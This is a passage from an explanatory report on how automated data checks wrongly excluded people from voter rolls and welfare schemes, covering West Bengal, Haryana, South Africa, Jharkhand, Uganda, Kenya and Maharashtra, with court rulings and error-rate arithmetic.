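| Before the April 2026 election | All deletions, West Bengal | About 9.1 million |

The Commission never explained the fall to 9.5 million. The Reporters' Collective confirmed that in at least one state the Commission kept adjusting the software, which brought the number down. Officials told the press that only 2.4 million of the 9.5 million would receive a notice. Then the Commission added new filters, and within three weeks its system had prepared notices for more than 18 percent of the state's voters.

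A human check was supposed to come next. The Commission told the Supreme Court that electoral registration officers, who are legally responsible for the roll in each constituency, signed notices "after application of mind". Officers in Kolkata and Nadia told The Reporters' Collective that they and a few deputies were signing 4,000 to 5,000 a day. One person signing that many in eight hours would have six or seven seconds for each notice. The officers had no written instructions on what evidence would clear a voter. A booth-level officer said he served notices even where names differed by a single syllable, because he would not risk a mistake. Another thought half the people summoned in his booth would not have had to come if the Commission had let him decide.

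The roll of 28 February marked voters whose cases were unresolved as "under adjudication". They stayed on the list but could not vote until a judicial officer cleared them. The Supreme Court had arranged for these officers on 20 February, some of them from neighbouring states. By 23 March the officers had decided 3.2 million cases, and nearly 40 percent of those voters did not appear on the first list of cleared names, according to Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site.

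Most of the 9.1 million deletions did not result from the flags. Officials left out more than 5.8 million people, about 64 percent of all deletions, at the first stage, when they collected forms, according to a petition by Prasenjit Bose of the West Bengal Congress party reported in The New Indian Express' *Bengal SIR* (2026). These were mainly people whom officials had recorded as dead, moved, absent or registered twice, and the total does not separate the dead from the rest. The 2.7 million exclusions after adjudication make up about 30 percent. The remaining 600,000 or so presumably include unmapped voters who failed their hearings. The split is approximate because the figures come from different sources.

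About four in five of the 13.1 million people whom the software flagged in December kept their place on the roll. Later appeal tribunal decisions suggest that many of the 2.7 million exclusions were wrong.

### What the tribunals have decided

By 7 August 2026 the tribunals had decided 82,782 of about 3.8 million appeals. In 91 percent of these decisions the voter ended up on the roll, according to official figures reported by Chatterjee in *West Bengal SIR*. The Commission's affidavit in September gave the number of decisions as 102,231. At the average pace since March, the tribunals would need about 18 years to decide the rest.

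The most recent figures come from a Supreme Court hearing on 23 November. Prashant Bhushan, a lawyer for the petitioners, said tribunals had restored the voter in about 93 percent of the deletion appeals they had decided, as Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR* reports. The judges ordered the Commission to set up more tribunals and told the tribunals to hear deletion cases first, especially where local elections are due.

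A success rate above 90 percent suggests that many of the original decisions were wrong, but it covers less than 3 percent of all appeals, and those were not a random sample. People with lawyers, passports or an urgent reason may have reached a tribunal sooner. One of them was Mohtab Sheikh, a Congress candidate who could not file his nomination because he was under adjudication. A tribunal found a "data inconsistency" in his father's details but no valid ground for keeping him off the roll.

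The official 91 percent may also cover both appeals by excluded voters and appeals against people's inclusion. Lawyers told the Supreme Court in August that 80 percent of the 3.8 million appeals challenge somebody's inclusion, according to Jain (2026), in *West Bengal SIR*, though Chatterjee treats them all as coming from excluded voters. The Commission itself filed many of these challenges. Hindustan Times' *In 7k WB booths, all cleared voters face EC exclusion plea* (2026) reports that in 7,000 polling booths it has appealed against every voter whom the judicial officers cleared. If the 80 percent figure is right, only about 760,000 appeals come from excluded voters. But when Bhushan asked the judges in November to let people with pending appeals vote, he spoke of 2.2 million such appeals. The Commission's affidavit gave no breakdown, so the true number of appeals from excluded voters is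 unknown.

### From the voter roll to the ration list

In May 2026 West Bengal's new chief minister, Suvendu Adhikari of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), said that no dead person, "illegal infiltrator" or non-Indian would receive benefits meant for citizens. On 4 June the state's food department gave its officials until 15 June to remove ineligible people from the subsidised food scheme. The Reporters' Collective, which obtained the order, reported that it does not mention infiltrators or non-Indians. Officials were to remove people recorded in the revision as dead, moved, absent or holding several voter cards, along with flagged voters whose details adjudicators had found incorrect.

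The state has a legitimate reason to compare the two lists, since anyone who has died or holds two cards should be removed from both. Inspectors were also supposed to visit homes, which should reveal when a cardholder recorded as dead is alive.

But removing someone can be correct for a voter roll and wrong for a ration list. If a labourer moves from Malda to Kolkata, officials should remove her from the Malda roll, because voters register where they live, but she is still poor and still needs rations. The same goes for a man who was away working when the booth officer visited.

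If the adjudicator decides that Anita Xalxo's father's name is wrong, her own name goes onto the list of deleted voters, which the food inspector collects from the election office. The inspector can see that she exists and is poor, but his job is to confirm the deletion and check whether she qualifies for one of two exemptions. Neither exemption depends on how the software spelt her father's name, so his check would not correct the error.

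The first exemption covers people who have appealed to a tribunal, so it protects those who understood the notice and could manage the paperwork. If only 760,000 excluded voters have appealed, it does not cover at least 1.9 million of the 2.7 million whom adjudicators excluded. Some of them may have applied to rejoin the roll as new voters. Election offices received 3.4 million new-voter applications between mid-December and early August, but the order, as The Reporters' Collective describes it, makes no exception for people who applied this way.

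The second exemption covers people who have applied for citizenship under the Citizenship Amendment Act. The act offers citizenship to migrants of six religions from three neighbouring countries, but not to Muslims. Oddly, the exemption lets an applicant for citizenship keep her rations, while an Indian who has done nothing about a spelling error can lose hers.

Opponents of the order estimated in one petition that 3.5 million to 6 million ration cards could become inactive if the state applied the link mechanically, according to Roy in *Plea claims people not getting rations after West Bengal SIR exclusion*. This is a forecast, not a count of cancelled cards.

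Other schemes have followed. The state's minister for women said women deleted from the roll would not receive payments from Annapurna, a monthly cash scheme, unless they had appealed or applied for citizenship. In August officials were preparing to drop at least 57,000 names from a housing scheme because the revision had removed them from the roll, according to Hindustan Times' *57,000 names to be dropped from Bengal housing scheme beneficiaries list* (2026).

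A similar idea has since come up nationally. On 30 October Rajiv Ranjan Singh, the central government's minister for village councils, said that welfare schemes would identify people by biometrics and their voter card number instead of Aadhaar. After an outcry, he said on 6 November that the voter card would be used alongside Aadhaar. He argued that anybody can get an Aadhaar card within five minutes, and that a second check would get money to real beneficiaries without middlemen. Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026), which opposes the plan, concedes that he has a point, since Delhi had more Aadhaar numbers than adults in 2015. But a voter card is a poor remedy, because only adult citizens can hold one and each is tied to a single constituency. The check would fail for children and many migrants even if the roll had no errors. No formal order had appeared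 by 16 November.

### What the courts have settled

On 27 May 2026, in *Association For Democratic Reforms versus Election Commission of India* (2026), the Supreme Court of India upheld the Commission's power to carry out the revision. The judges found that the revision advances free and fair elections, as the public broadcaster reported in News On AIR's *Supreme Court upholds legality of ECI's Special Intensive Revision of electoral rolls* (2026). But they also held that the Commission's decisions "cannot assume finality on the question of citizenship", as quoted by Newswav, and that it must refer doubtful cases to the central government. A deletion therefore does not prove that a person is a foreigner, although politicians in West Bengal have talked as if it did.

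The case came from Bihar, where the Commission had not used the five checks. On 28 October, the Commission's lawyer argued that the judges had already examined every step of the revision. Justice Joymalya Bagchi corrected him, saying the court had allowed the flags in West Bengal only as an interim measure and had not ruled on their legality (Roy, *We are yet to decide on validity of logical discrepancy in SIR*). The judges also asked how somebody who was already on the 2003 list could count as a logical discrepancy (Jain, 2026, *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement*). The election that the flags affected had ended six months earlier.

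On food rations, the courts have helped people one at a time. *Denial Of Ration Benefits Due To SIR Deletion* (Das, 2026) reports that on 1 July the Calcutta High Court, the senior court for West Bengal, declined to suspend the ration checks, because no affected person had objected. Two weeks later the Supreme Court remarked that people off the roll remain entitled to certain benefits, and sent the petitioner to the High Court. *Can Deletion From Electoral Roll Justify Denial Of Ration?* (Das, 2026) reports that on 29 July the High Court temporarily protected one man's rations. In November a petitioner asked the Supreme Court for a one-line clarification that would cover everybody, but Justice Bagchi said the case before the court concerned only the voter roll.

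### Bad data or deliberate design

The flags fell very unevenly. The Commission publishes its rolls as scanned images, so Alt News digitised 1.28 million entries from six constituencies and used AI tools to infer each voter's religion from the full name. It then compared the shares under adjudication on 28 February:

| Constituency | Muslim voters under adjudication | Hindu voters under adjudication |
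|---|---|---|
| Samserganj | 55.1% | 2.3% |
| Mothabari | 54.2% | 3.0% |
| Manikchak | 50.6% | 1.2% |
| Baharampur | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| All six combined | 42.2% | 3.5% |

In the two constituencies not listed separately, both in Kolkata, a Muslim voter was about three times as likely as a Hindu voter to be under adjudication. Guessing religion from names produces some mistakes, but far too few to create a gap like Manikchak's. The bigger limitation is that Alt News chose six of the 294 constituencies, so its combined ratio of 12 to 1 is not an estimate for the state. The Reporters' Collective saw the same tendency in the Commission's own data, with the most notices in Muslim-majority districts such as Malda and Murshidabad.

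The evidence about women is much weaker. Governance Now reports that many of the roughly 130 million names removed nationwide belonged to Muslims, women and the poor, but it gives no rates. Women make up about half of all voters, so many of the removed names would be theirs even if they were not removed at a higher rate than men. Women probably are flagged more often, though this still needs to be measured, because they often change their names and move when they marry. Many Bengali Muslim women, for example, change their name from Khatun to Bibi.

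Neutral rules applied to bad data could account for part of the religious gap. Muslim names have many accepted English spellings and abbreviations, and larger families are flagged by the rule about shared ancestors. Poor scans are a weaker explanation, because a badly scanned roll in Manikchak should have affected Hindu voters too, and only 1.2 percent of them were under adjudication. Names can't explain the whole gap either, because Samserganj and Baharampur are in the same district and went through the same software, yet the share of Muslim voters under adjudication was five times as high in Samserganj. Local differences in family size might explain some of that difference. Officials' decisions might too, since the February count came after weeks of hearings and reflects those decisions as well as the software's output.

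Gupta thinks the design was deliberate. The sitting government picks the commissioners, outsiders cannot inspect the software, and the Commission has often run the revision just before a state election. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that officials should presume that anyone already on the roll belongs there, and in the revision of 2002 to 2004 enumerators filled in the records themselves. The new revision moved the work and the risk to the voter. Citing *The Indian Express*, Gupta notes that two of the Commission's three members objected on the record at least 14 times in ten months to how their colleagues were running the revision and its database.

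The order of events also looks bad. Only 3 percent of West Bengal's voters were unmapped, with surprisingly few near the Bangladesh border. The Commission then used its software to check voters who did have a link to the old roll, and the new flags were concentrated in border districts with many Muslims. An agency determined to find more suspects would have acted this way, but so might one that honestly feared voters were falsely claiming ancestors on that roll.

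The case for recklessness is much stronger than the case for intent. The Commission knew from Bihar that such software produced many false suspects, and by 29 December its staff had admitted that the conversion was faulty. It kept issuing notices in bulk, without written rules for clearing people, and the election took place before most appeals had been heard. Bad data does not excuse any of those choices. Alt News says it does not claim to know whether the Commission picked its rules because of whom they would catch.

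The Commission could answer much of it from its own files by publishing how many voters each rule flagged in each constituency and letting independent readers check a random sample of those voters against the paper rolls. If most of the mismatches disappeared when a Bengali speaker read the page, the machine reading would be the cause. If they remained, and came mainly from the rule about large families, the Commission would have to explain why it treated having six siblings as suspicious.

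## Out-of-date records of death, work and income

In Telangana, software wrongly recorded poor families as owning strangers' cars, but an agency can also wrongly refuse someone after finding the right record, because the facts in it are out of date or were never true. This happened to living pensioners whom Haryana's family database listed as dead. South Africa refused a grant to unemployed adults because old files showed them as employed, and later because money had passed through their bank accounts.

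### How quickly records age

If 2 percent of people lose or find a job each month, the share whose status has changed at least once after n months is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 22 percent after a year and 38 percent after two.

Some of those people will have returned to their earlier status. A man who lost his job in March may have another by October, which makes his old record correct again even though nobody updated it. If 2 percent of the people in each status switch to the other every month, the share of records that are wrong n months after they were made is (1 − 0.96ⁿ)/2, or 19 percent after one year and 31 percent after two. A record that misses a death stays wrong until somebody enters the death.

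Averages also don't show who is most affected by errors. If a fifth of people do casual work and have a 10 percent chance of changing status each month, while everybody else's status never changes, the average is still 2 percent a month. After a year, only 14 percent of the population has changed status, but 72 percent of the casual workers have, and they are the people most likely to need a grant.

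### Living pensioners recorded as dead in Haryana

In September 2022 Dhuli Chand, aged 103, put on wedding clothes and rode a chariot, accompanied by a band, to meet officials in Rohtak and convince them that he was alive. Haryana state had stopped his pension six months earlier. Its old-age allowance at the time paid 2,750 rupees ($33) a month to people aged 60 and over on low incomes, according to the Pulitzer Center.

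The state decides who qualifies using its family ID database, the Parivar Pehchan Patra, which records each household's members, ages, caste and income and links them to other government files. The Reporters' Collective wrote that an algorithm had inferred that Chand was dead. The government gave legislators a more ordinary explanation of such cases in the Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Response to Calling Attention Motion No. 23* (2023). Anyone who registers a death in Haryana must enter the dead person's Aadhaar number, and the family database then automatically marks the holder of that number as dead. Some people had entered their own number by mistake, so a son registering his father's death could be marked as dead himself. Relatives can also report a death directly with a death certificate.

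If the government is right, the program matched a number exactly and used no prediction or machine learning. The government's explanation is fairly believable because it is specific and reflects poorly on the state, but the government did not say how many living people were wrongly recorded as dead this way. It also did not mention any step that compares the name behind the Aadhaar number with the name on the death form, which would have caught most such errors.

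Some false death records came in clusters. The Tribune reported that 52 pensioners in three villages, 23 of them in one village, had not been paid for a year after officials wrongly marked them as dead. A single clerk repeatedly entering the informant's number could have caused this, as could a fault the government has not described.

### Pensions stopped and restored

Between the start of 2022 and 18 February 2023, Haryana stopped 104,655 pensions of all kinds based on the family database and restored 67,614 of them, according to the Haryana Vidhan Sabha's *Survey of Eligible Families* (2023). Yamunanagar district distorts these totals because officials there stopped 37,988 pensions and restored 90 percent of them, which looks like the result of a single bulk error. Officials in the other 21 districts had restored half of the pensions they stopped.

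By late August the state had halted the old-age allowance for 63,353 people and restored it to 44,050 of them, or 70 percent. Of the 19,303 who remained cut off, 17,661 were confirmed dead in the national register of deaths. For each dead person the database found on the pension list, the state also stopped about two and a half pensions that it later restored.

These counts cover every reason for stopping a pension, including income and age. The closest figure for people wrongly recorded as dead is the 7,583 requests to "Mark as Alive" that the state received between July 2021 and August 2023. It had settled all but 160, though it may have refused some of those it settled. The figure also leaves out people who never learned why their money had stopped. The Pulitzer Center reports that in neighbouring Rajasthan, the family of Sangri Devi, a visually impaired pensioner, learned only when reporters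 visited that the government had declared her dead.

If a Haryana pensioner is wrongly recorded as dead, the pensioner or a relative files a request on a website to correct the record, and district officials then verify in person that the pensioner is alive. Pensioners in Rohtak told The Tribune that they had been going from office to office for months. Shakila, who is 20, had been trying to recover her disability pension for more than three years.

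The government's best defence is that the same database also finds people whom the old system missed. By August 2023 it had brought the old-age allowance to 103,828 people who did not have to apply, and the number of food cards for poor families had risen by more than a third since January 2022. But the state could have done this without stopping anyone's allowance before checking. If it had kept paying all 63,353 people their 2,750 rupees a month, about 53 million rupees a month would have gone to those who stayed cut off. By stopping first, it withheld 121 million rupees a month from those whose allowance it later restored.

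### South Africa's monthly checks

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for working-age adults with little or no income. It pays R370 (about $23) a month to about eight million people, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. People apply online, and every month the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks them again:

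1. It looks for the applicant in government databases, including those for population records, unemployment insurance, student aid and tax. An entry that suggests death, a salary or other support can lead to refusal.
2. It checks with the applicant's bank whether more than R624 came into the account that month.
3. If the two results conflict, the bank's takes precedence under regulations of April 2022.
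4. It approves or declines the grant for that month.

At first SASSA relied mainly on the databases. Officials told researchers at SALDRU, a South African research unit, that the unemployment data were more than one to two years old. In 2021 the researchers estimated that SASSA was wrongly rejecting 35 percent of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million of 13 million, according to the High Court's judgment on the grant (Twala, 2025, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*). The simple formula also gives 35 percent if the file is 18 months old and 2.4 percent of people change status each month. That makes the estimate plausible, but the researchers based it on assumptions about the job market, and nobody had traced the rejected applicants.

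Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that a lawyer for the grant's critics told judges in August 2026 that database errors might wrongly exclude as many as 33 percent of applicants. This figure seems to be a version of the 2021 estimate, which predates the bank check. SASSA has since said that it updates the databases more often.

### What the bank check gets wrong

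Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, surveyed 900 poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024. They judged that 76 percent qualified in an average month. The researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which brought the court case, and they relied on what people said about their own incomes. They also compared SASSA's reasons for refusal with respondents' circumstances:

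| Reason SASSA gave | Share of refusals | Respondents' actual circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Income found, mainly by the bank check | 71.0% | 24.1% had income above the limit |
| Failed identity check | 10.6% | 2.5% had no valid ID |
| Registered for unemployment insurance | 6.0% | 3.3% received more than R624 from it |
| Registered for student aid | 4.2% | None received it |
| On the government payroll | 0.1% | None earned more than R624 from it |

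The two percentage columns have different bases, so the gap between them is not an error rate. The student-aid row shows errors more clearly, because SASSA refused about 13 respondents a month on the ground that they were receiving student aid, and none of them was.

Old entries in the insurance, student and payroll files account for about a tenth of these refusals. Most came from the bank check, which uses recent data but often counts other deposits as income. Howson and colleagues examined 230 descriptions of deposits that had led to refusals. Of these, 109 were one-off donations, many probably from within the household, 51 were sums the applicant was holding for somebody else, and only 31 were pay for work. One person had lent a bank account to a mother who sewed clothes for church members. If a woman receives R650 and passes it to her brother, the check can count it as income for each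 of them and refuse them both.

Brenda Mtshali, a widow who sells tomatoes in Soweto, suspects that SASSA sometimes refused her because of occasional loans from relatives, but it also refused her in months when she had received nothing extra. Context's *How is South Africa's welfare algorithm failing the poor?* reports her case and gives the survey's exclusion rate as 89.7 percent. The researchers deliberately chose people who had missed a payment, so this is not a national rate.

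Appeals have done little to correct these mistakes. Applicants cannot submit new evidence, so the appeal repeats the same automated checks on the same data. Of 10 million appeals in the 2023/24 financial year, 98 percent failed. Repeating a check on wrong data will usually produce the same wrong result, so this failure rate is weak evidence for officials' claim that the checks were working. West Bengal's tribunals, which could look at a case afresh, mostly sided with the voter.

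### The court case

On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group. Both sides had accepted that the government databases were unreliable, and Twala called it "absurd" to expect applicants to keep them up to date. He declared the database checks and the bank test unconstitutional. Under his ruling, income means regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support means regular money a person is legally entitled to. Gifts and money held for others therefore don't count. He also ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices and new evidence on appeal.

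Twala also found that the state was using the checks to keep people off the grant and save money. The figures give this finding some support. The government had estimated that 18.3 million people fell below the income limit, but the Treasury had funded only about 8.5 million grants, close to the average of 8.6 million a month that SASSA approved in mid-2024. But the Treasury bases its budget partly on the previous year's spending, so the number of approvals could also have determined the budget. SASSA has never refused anyone on the ground that the budget had run out.

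The Treasury argued that no other method could prove individual income as reliably, and that without the bank test the state would pay people who didn't need the grant. The ruling would indeed leave a gap, because without the two automated checks the regulations provide only for a declaration by the applicant and a questionnaire. The Treasury also said that ignoring gifts and loans would raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year. If so, the bank test saves that money largely by counting help from relatives as income.

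In March 2025 Twala gave the state permission to appeal against the whole judgment. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury said expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, and that one judge asked whether people too poor to buy a cellphone should have to apply online. The state's lawyer said a refused applicant could correct the relevant database, a duty Twala had called absurd. The court had not ruled by 25 November. The government has extended the grant to March 2028 and put its plan for permanent income support on hold until the judgment.

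Even when the data is correct, the grant can exclude people who have too little money to eat properly, because its income limit is out of date. The government set the limit at R624 in 2022, when that matched the official food poverty line. The line is now R855.

### How much of this is machine learning

Published evidence shows very little use of AI in South Africa's social grant checks. The bank test adds up a month's deposits and compares the total with R624. allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* (2026) links the grant system to AI mainly by arguing that many AI systems will also make automated decisions about people. Machine learning may play a peripheral role in fraud checks. Howson and colleagues report that the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) used an algorithm to flag some ID numbers as fraud risks and then required those applicants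 to pass a face recognition check. That algorithm could be a trained model or a list of rules.

Haryana's system is harder to judge. The Reporters' Collective describes it as using AI and says states running such software have refused to release the code. Haryana says it built the database without an outside company, so it cannot cite a vendor's rights as Telangana did.

### Different facts need different repairs

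Once an official has confirmed that a pensioner is alive, the correction stays valid until she dies, so a careful check is worth the effort. Haryana already had the staff for this in its 19,825 local committees for verifying families' details. Visiting all 63,353 people before stopping their allowance would have meant about three visits per committee.

By July 2024, South Africa was assessing 17.1 million applicants a month, far too many to visit. A correction might last only a few weeks, since a woman who proves in June that a deposit belonged to her mother can fail the same test in July. More up-to-date databases would help applicants whom SASSA refuses because of an old job or an old student loan. To help most of the others, the government would have to change what counts as income, as Twala ordered, and let people explain a deposit.

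The Institute for Economic Justice also wants SASSA to measure income over a longer period. That would help a casual worker who earns R1,000 every third month, because her average is only R333. But it would bring back some of the old delay. A man who earned R3,000 a month and then lost his job would still have a three-month average of R1,000 two months later, and SASSA would refuse him even though he had no income. Using the lower of the latest month's income and the average would cover both of them, but SASSA would also pay some better-off people after one bad month.

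## Identity checks that fail for the right person

A woman with an accurate income record can still lose her grant if the paying agency fails to confirm that the record is hers. She has to get through three steps, and a different office is usually responsible for each, but officials often treat the problem as simply whether she has ID.

| Step | How it fails | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| She holds an ID | She has no birth certificate to apply with, or the ID shows the wrong birth date | The ID office registers her or corrects the entry |
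| Her benefit record carries her ID number | A clerk mistyped a digit or never entered the number | The welfare office enters the right number |
| She passes authentication when she collects | Farm work has worn down her fingerprints, her face has changed since the photo, or she has no phone or network | The paying office accepts another proof |

If a woman's ration card has her neighbour's ID number on it, a more accurate fingerprint scanner won't help her. A new ID won't help either if the ration shop has no mobile signal.

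To check someone's identity with Aadhaar, a shop or office sends their number to a central database with a fingerprint, a one-time code from their phone or some other proof. *A Comprehensive Survey of Aadhar and Security Issues* (2020) explains that the database returns only a yes or no, without personal details. This protects people's privacy, but a count of refusals doesn't show how many were impostors and how many were the right person with worn fingerprints.

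### How small failure rates add up

The false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that a check rejects. If 1,000 pensioners each press their own finger on a scanner and it rejects 20 of them, the rate is 2 percent. An agency can reduce the rate by lowering the threshold for a match, but more impostors will then pass. A rate measured in a laboratory excludes failures caused by network outages and missing phones.

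Suppose a pensioner needs a valid ID, a correctly linked number, a working network, a fingerprint match and a bank account in the same name, and each check succeeds 98 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, 90.4 percent of pensioners (0.98⁵) pass all five checks and nearly 10 percent fail at least one. If the same people fail every check, only 2 percent fail. The true figure for such a scheme lies between the two.

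Retrying is enough for most people, but not for those whose scans fail most often. Suppose a scanner rejects 40 percent of attempts by manual labourers, who are 5 percent of recipients, and 0.5 percent of attempts by everyone else. The average failure rate is about 2.5 percent, and if every recipient faced that rate, three tries would be enough for nearly all of them. But a labourer would fail all three tries 6.4 percent of the time. Over a year of monthly visits, 55 percent of labourers would go home without food at least once.

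### Fingerprint checks in Jharkhand's ration shops

The best evidence on what such checks do comes from *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), which studied the food scheme in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. The government sends grain every month to private dealers, who are supposed to sell it to cardholders at a token price. Some dealers hand over less than they should and sell the rest on the open market. Leakage is the difference between the grain the government sends and the grain households receive.

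In 2016 the state began giving dealers machines that check a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar. The three economists arranged for the state to choose at random which subdistricts got the machines first. Of 132 subdistricts, with about 15 million people on the food lists, 87 got them first and 45 waited. The economists then asked nearly 4,000 households what they had received and compared the answers with official records of grain sent out.

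The machines alone did not reduce leakage. A fingerprint shows that a cardholder came to the shop, but not that the dealer gave her the full amount. The government also kept sending dealers the same amount of grain regardless of what the machines recorded, so dealers lost nothing by cheating.

The check did hurt the roughly 23 percent of households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card at the start. In the areas with machines, the value of the food these households received fell by 10 percent on average. Averaged across all households, the loss was only about 2 percent, which a state could easily miss. The 10 percent figure also doesn't show how the loss was distributed, since it would be the same whether every unlinked household lost a tenth of its food or a tenth of them lost all of it.

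In July 2017 the state began using the machines' records to calculate how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and sent that much less. Many dealers had already sold that grain. Leakage fell sharply, but dealers passed roughly a fifth to a third of the cut on to households, which received less grain as a result. The state suspended the deductions after a few months.

All the subdistricts entered this second phase together, so it had no randomised comparison group. The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors make this point in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, and object to summaries suggesting that the experiment showed biometrics reducing leakage. They are right that the experiment found no such reduction, but the later fall in leakage is still reasonably good evidence that the deductions worked, because it began when they did. It supports checking dealers'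 stocks more than checking customers' fingerprints, although the stock check relied on records from the fingerprint machines.

The state was also cancelling cards, mostly to remove "ghosts", invented households whose rations somebody else collects. Close to 88 percent of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households, according to a report on the same research by The Wire, an Indian news site. Across all the reforms, Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 million to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Some may have failed a fingerprint check, but many never reached the scanner because their card had been cancelled or the dealer had no grain.

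### Uganda's old-age grant

In Uganda, people can be denied a benefit because their ID is wrong. The government pays a small monthly Senior Citizens' Grant to people aged 80 and over, and uses the national ID, Ndaga Muntu, to establish their age. Okye, a blind man of 88 from the east of the country, had no birth certificate when he registered. His card puts his age at 79, so he does not get the grant. Even if a fingerprint scanner identified him correctly, he would still be refused because his recorded age is wrong.

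*Chased Away and Left to Die* (Cioffi, Kiira and colleagues, 2021) describes Okye's case. The report is by a human rights centre at New York University and two Ugandan groups, the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights (ISER) and Unwanted Witness. Correcting a card cost at least 50,000 shillings ($14), about 20 days' income for someone on the extreme poverty line. Okye was also unable to travel to the district office.

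Cioffi and colleagues calculated that 23 to 33 percent of Ugandan adults had no card. The lower figure rests on numbers from the interior minister, who said in 2020 that the ID authority had printed 18.32 million cards and issued 15.23 million. About 3.1 million printed cards had therefore not been issued, while roughly 4.5 million adults had no card. Some of the unissued cards may have been replacements or belonged to people who had died, but many Ugandans without a card had probably already registered and were waiting to receive it.

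The higher figure depends on an audit that counted 12.7 million issued cards in 2019. The ID authority had reported 14.6 million the year before. A cumulative total can't go down, so at least one count is wrong, and 33 percent is better treated as an upper limit.

The figures for older people are more consistent. Local officials checking their communities found at least 50,000 who had an error on their ID or had been unable to register. In February 2022 the government said that 54,559 older people would miss the grant because they had no national ID, according to Nile Post's *Gov’t dragged to court over mandatory use of national IDs by elderly* (2022). Uganda had about 197,700 people over 80, so if all 54,559 had reached that age, the ID requirement excluded more than a quarter of the people the grant is for.

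Public health centres have also required the ID since 2019. In February 2021 the researchers were at a centre in Kayunga when a pregnant woman named Rebecca arrived bleeding, and health workers told her they would not treat her without a card. The researchers interviewed 459 people, including 162 health workers and administrators. They did not choose these people at random, so the interviews show how people get turned away but not how often. According to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2021), the findings quickly led to one policy change, with the government dropping its announced plan to require the ID for Covid-19 vaccines after ISER and Unwanted Witness sued.

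The rule for the old-age grant has been harder to change. ISER, Unwanted Witness and a health policy group filed a case in April 2022, according to Privacy International's *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another*. Privacy International supplied an expert statement for their side. Biometric Update's *Ugandan digital ID on trial* reports that the government told the court there was "no evidence" of exclusion and that the ID system was "all inclusive". That is hard to reconcile with the 54,559 people the government had counted two months before the case began.

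In 2025 Justice Boniface Wamala accepted that "misfeasance" by the agencies running the scheme had excluded eligible people, but he ordered no reforms, according to an opinion article in The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper. The article recommends that Uganda copy India's practice of registering elderly people at home. That would help Okye if the visiting official could also accept proof of age other than a birth certificate.

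### Kenyans in the refugee database

In north-eastern Kenya, a correct fingerprint match can keep a citizen from getting a national ID. During droughts, some Kenyan citizens, most of them ethnic Somalis, registered as refugees at camps such as Dadaab because the camps had food. Many were children whose parents enrolled them. When they turned 18 and applied for an ID, officials checked their fingerprints against the refugee database, found a match and refused the application. Haki na Sheria, a Kenyan legal-aid group, has estimated that this affected about 40,000 people.

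The software correctly identifies the applicant and the registered refugee as the same person, but it is a mistake to infer that she must be a foreigner. A more accurate search would make matters worse because it would also find the few double-registered citizens whom the current one misses. These applicants need officials to examine their claims to citizenship and then delete their refugee entries. The government has done this for some of them.

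A refugee who obtained a Kenyan ID could vote and claim services reserved for citizens, so officials have a reason to check whether applicants are refugees, and a fingerprint search is a sensible way to do it. A match should start an inquiry into where the applicant was born, and if she proves to be Kenyan, she should get her ID quickly.

### Face recognition as a requirement and as an alternative

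India has been adding face recognition to identity checks that use fingerprints and one-time codes. Since July 2025 the central government has required workers at anganwadis, the village centres that feed and care for small children, to confirm a mother's identity by face before giving her food to take home. The worker photographs her with the Poshan Tracker app, and software compares the picture with the one on file. Enrolment also relies on Aadhaar and on a code sent to the phone number linked to it. An old Aadhaar photo, a changed phone number or a weak signal can each stop the process, even if the worker has known the woman for years.

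Retired government employees in India have to prove each year that they are alive. They can do this by scanning their face with a phone instead of giving a fingerprint or visiting a bank, so pensioners with worn fingertips have another way to pass the check.

Suppose fingerprint checks fail for 5 percent of genuine users, face checks for 5 percent and phone codes for 20 percent, and the failures are independent. Requiring all three would shut out 28 percent of genuine users, while accepting any one would shut out only 0.05 percent, or one person in 2,000. Accepting any one is less secure, because an impostor has to defeat only the weakest check, but that risk seems worth taking for a monthly bag of food.

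### Maharashtra's unfinished checks

The largest recent removal happened in Maharashtra, the western Indian state that includes Mumbai. Shortly before the 2024 state election, the government launched the Ladki Bahin scheme, which pays 1,500 rupees (less than $20) a month to women from families with annual incomes below 250,000 rupees. In the second half of 2025, it told recipients to complete an online identity check called e-KYC ("electronic know your customer"). The process, which did not involve AI, relied on one-time codes sent to phones linked to Aadhaar. The form initially asked for the husband's or father's Aadhaar as well as the woman's own, which made it hard for widows to complete.

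The state moved the deadline more than once, finally to 30 April 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra’s Ladki Bahin Yojana Sees 68 Lakh Accounts Closed After E-KYC Drive* (a lakh is 100,000). By July it had removed more than 9.2 million of about 24.3 million women from the scheme, according to government records that *The Indian Express* reviewed, as reported in Outlook India's *Maharashtra Removes Over 92 Lakh Beneficiaries From Ladki Bahin Scheme After Verification* (2026).

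Maharashtra's women's department called reports of 9.2 million removals "factually incorrect and baseless" and gave its own figures, according to IANS's *Ladki Bahin scheme* (2026). Sam's *92 Lakh Names Dropped From Maharashtra's Ladki Bahin Yojana After Verification* cites a third set of figures from the broadcaster NDTV.

| Reason for removal | Outlook India | IANS | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not complete e-KYC | Nearly 6.2 million | Over 6 million | 5 to 5.5 million |
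| Family income too high | 1.6 million | About 1.5 million | Nearly 1.2 million |
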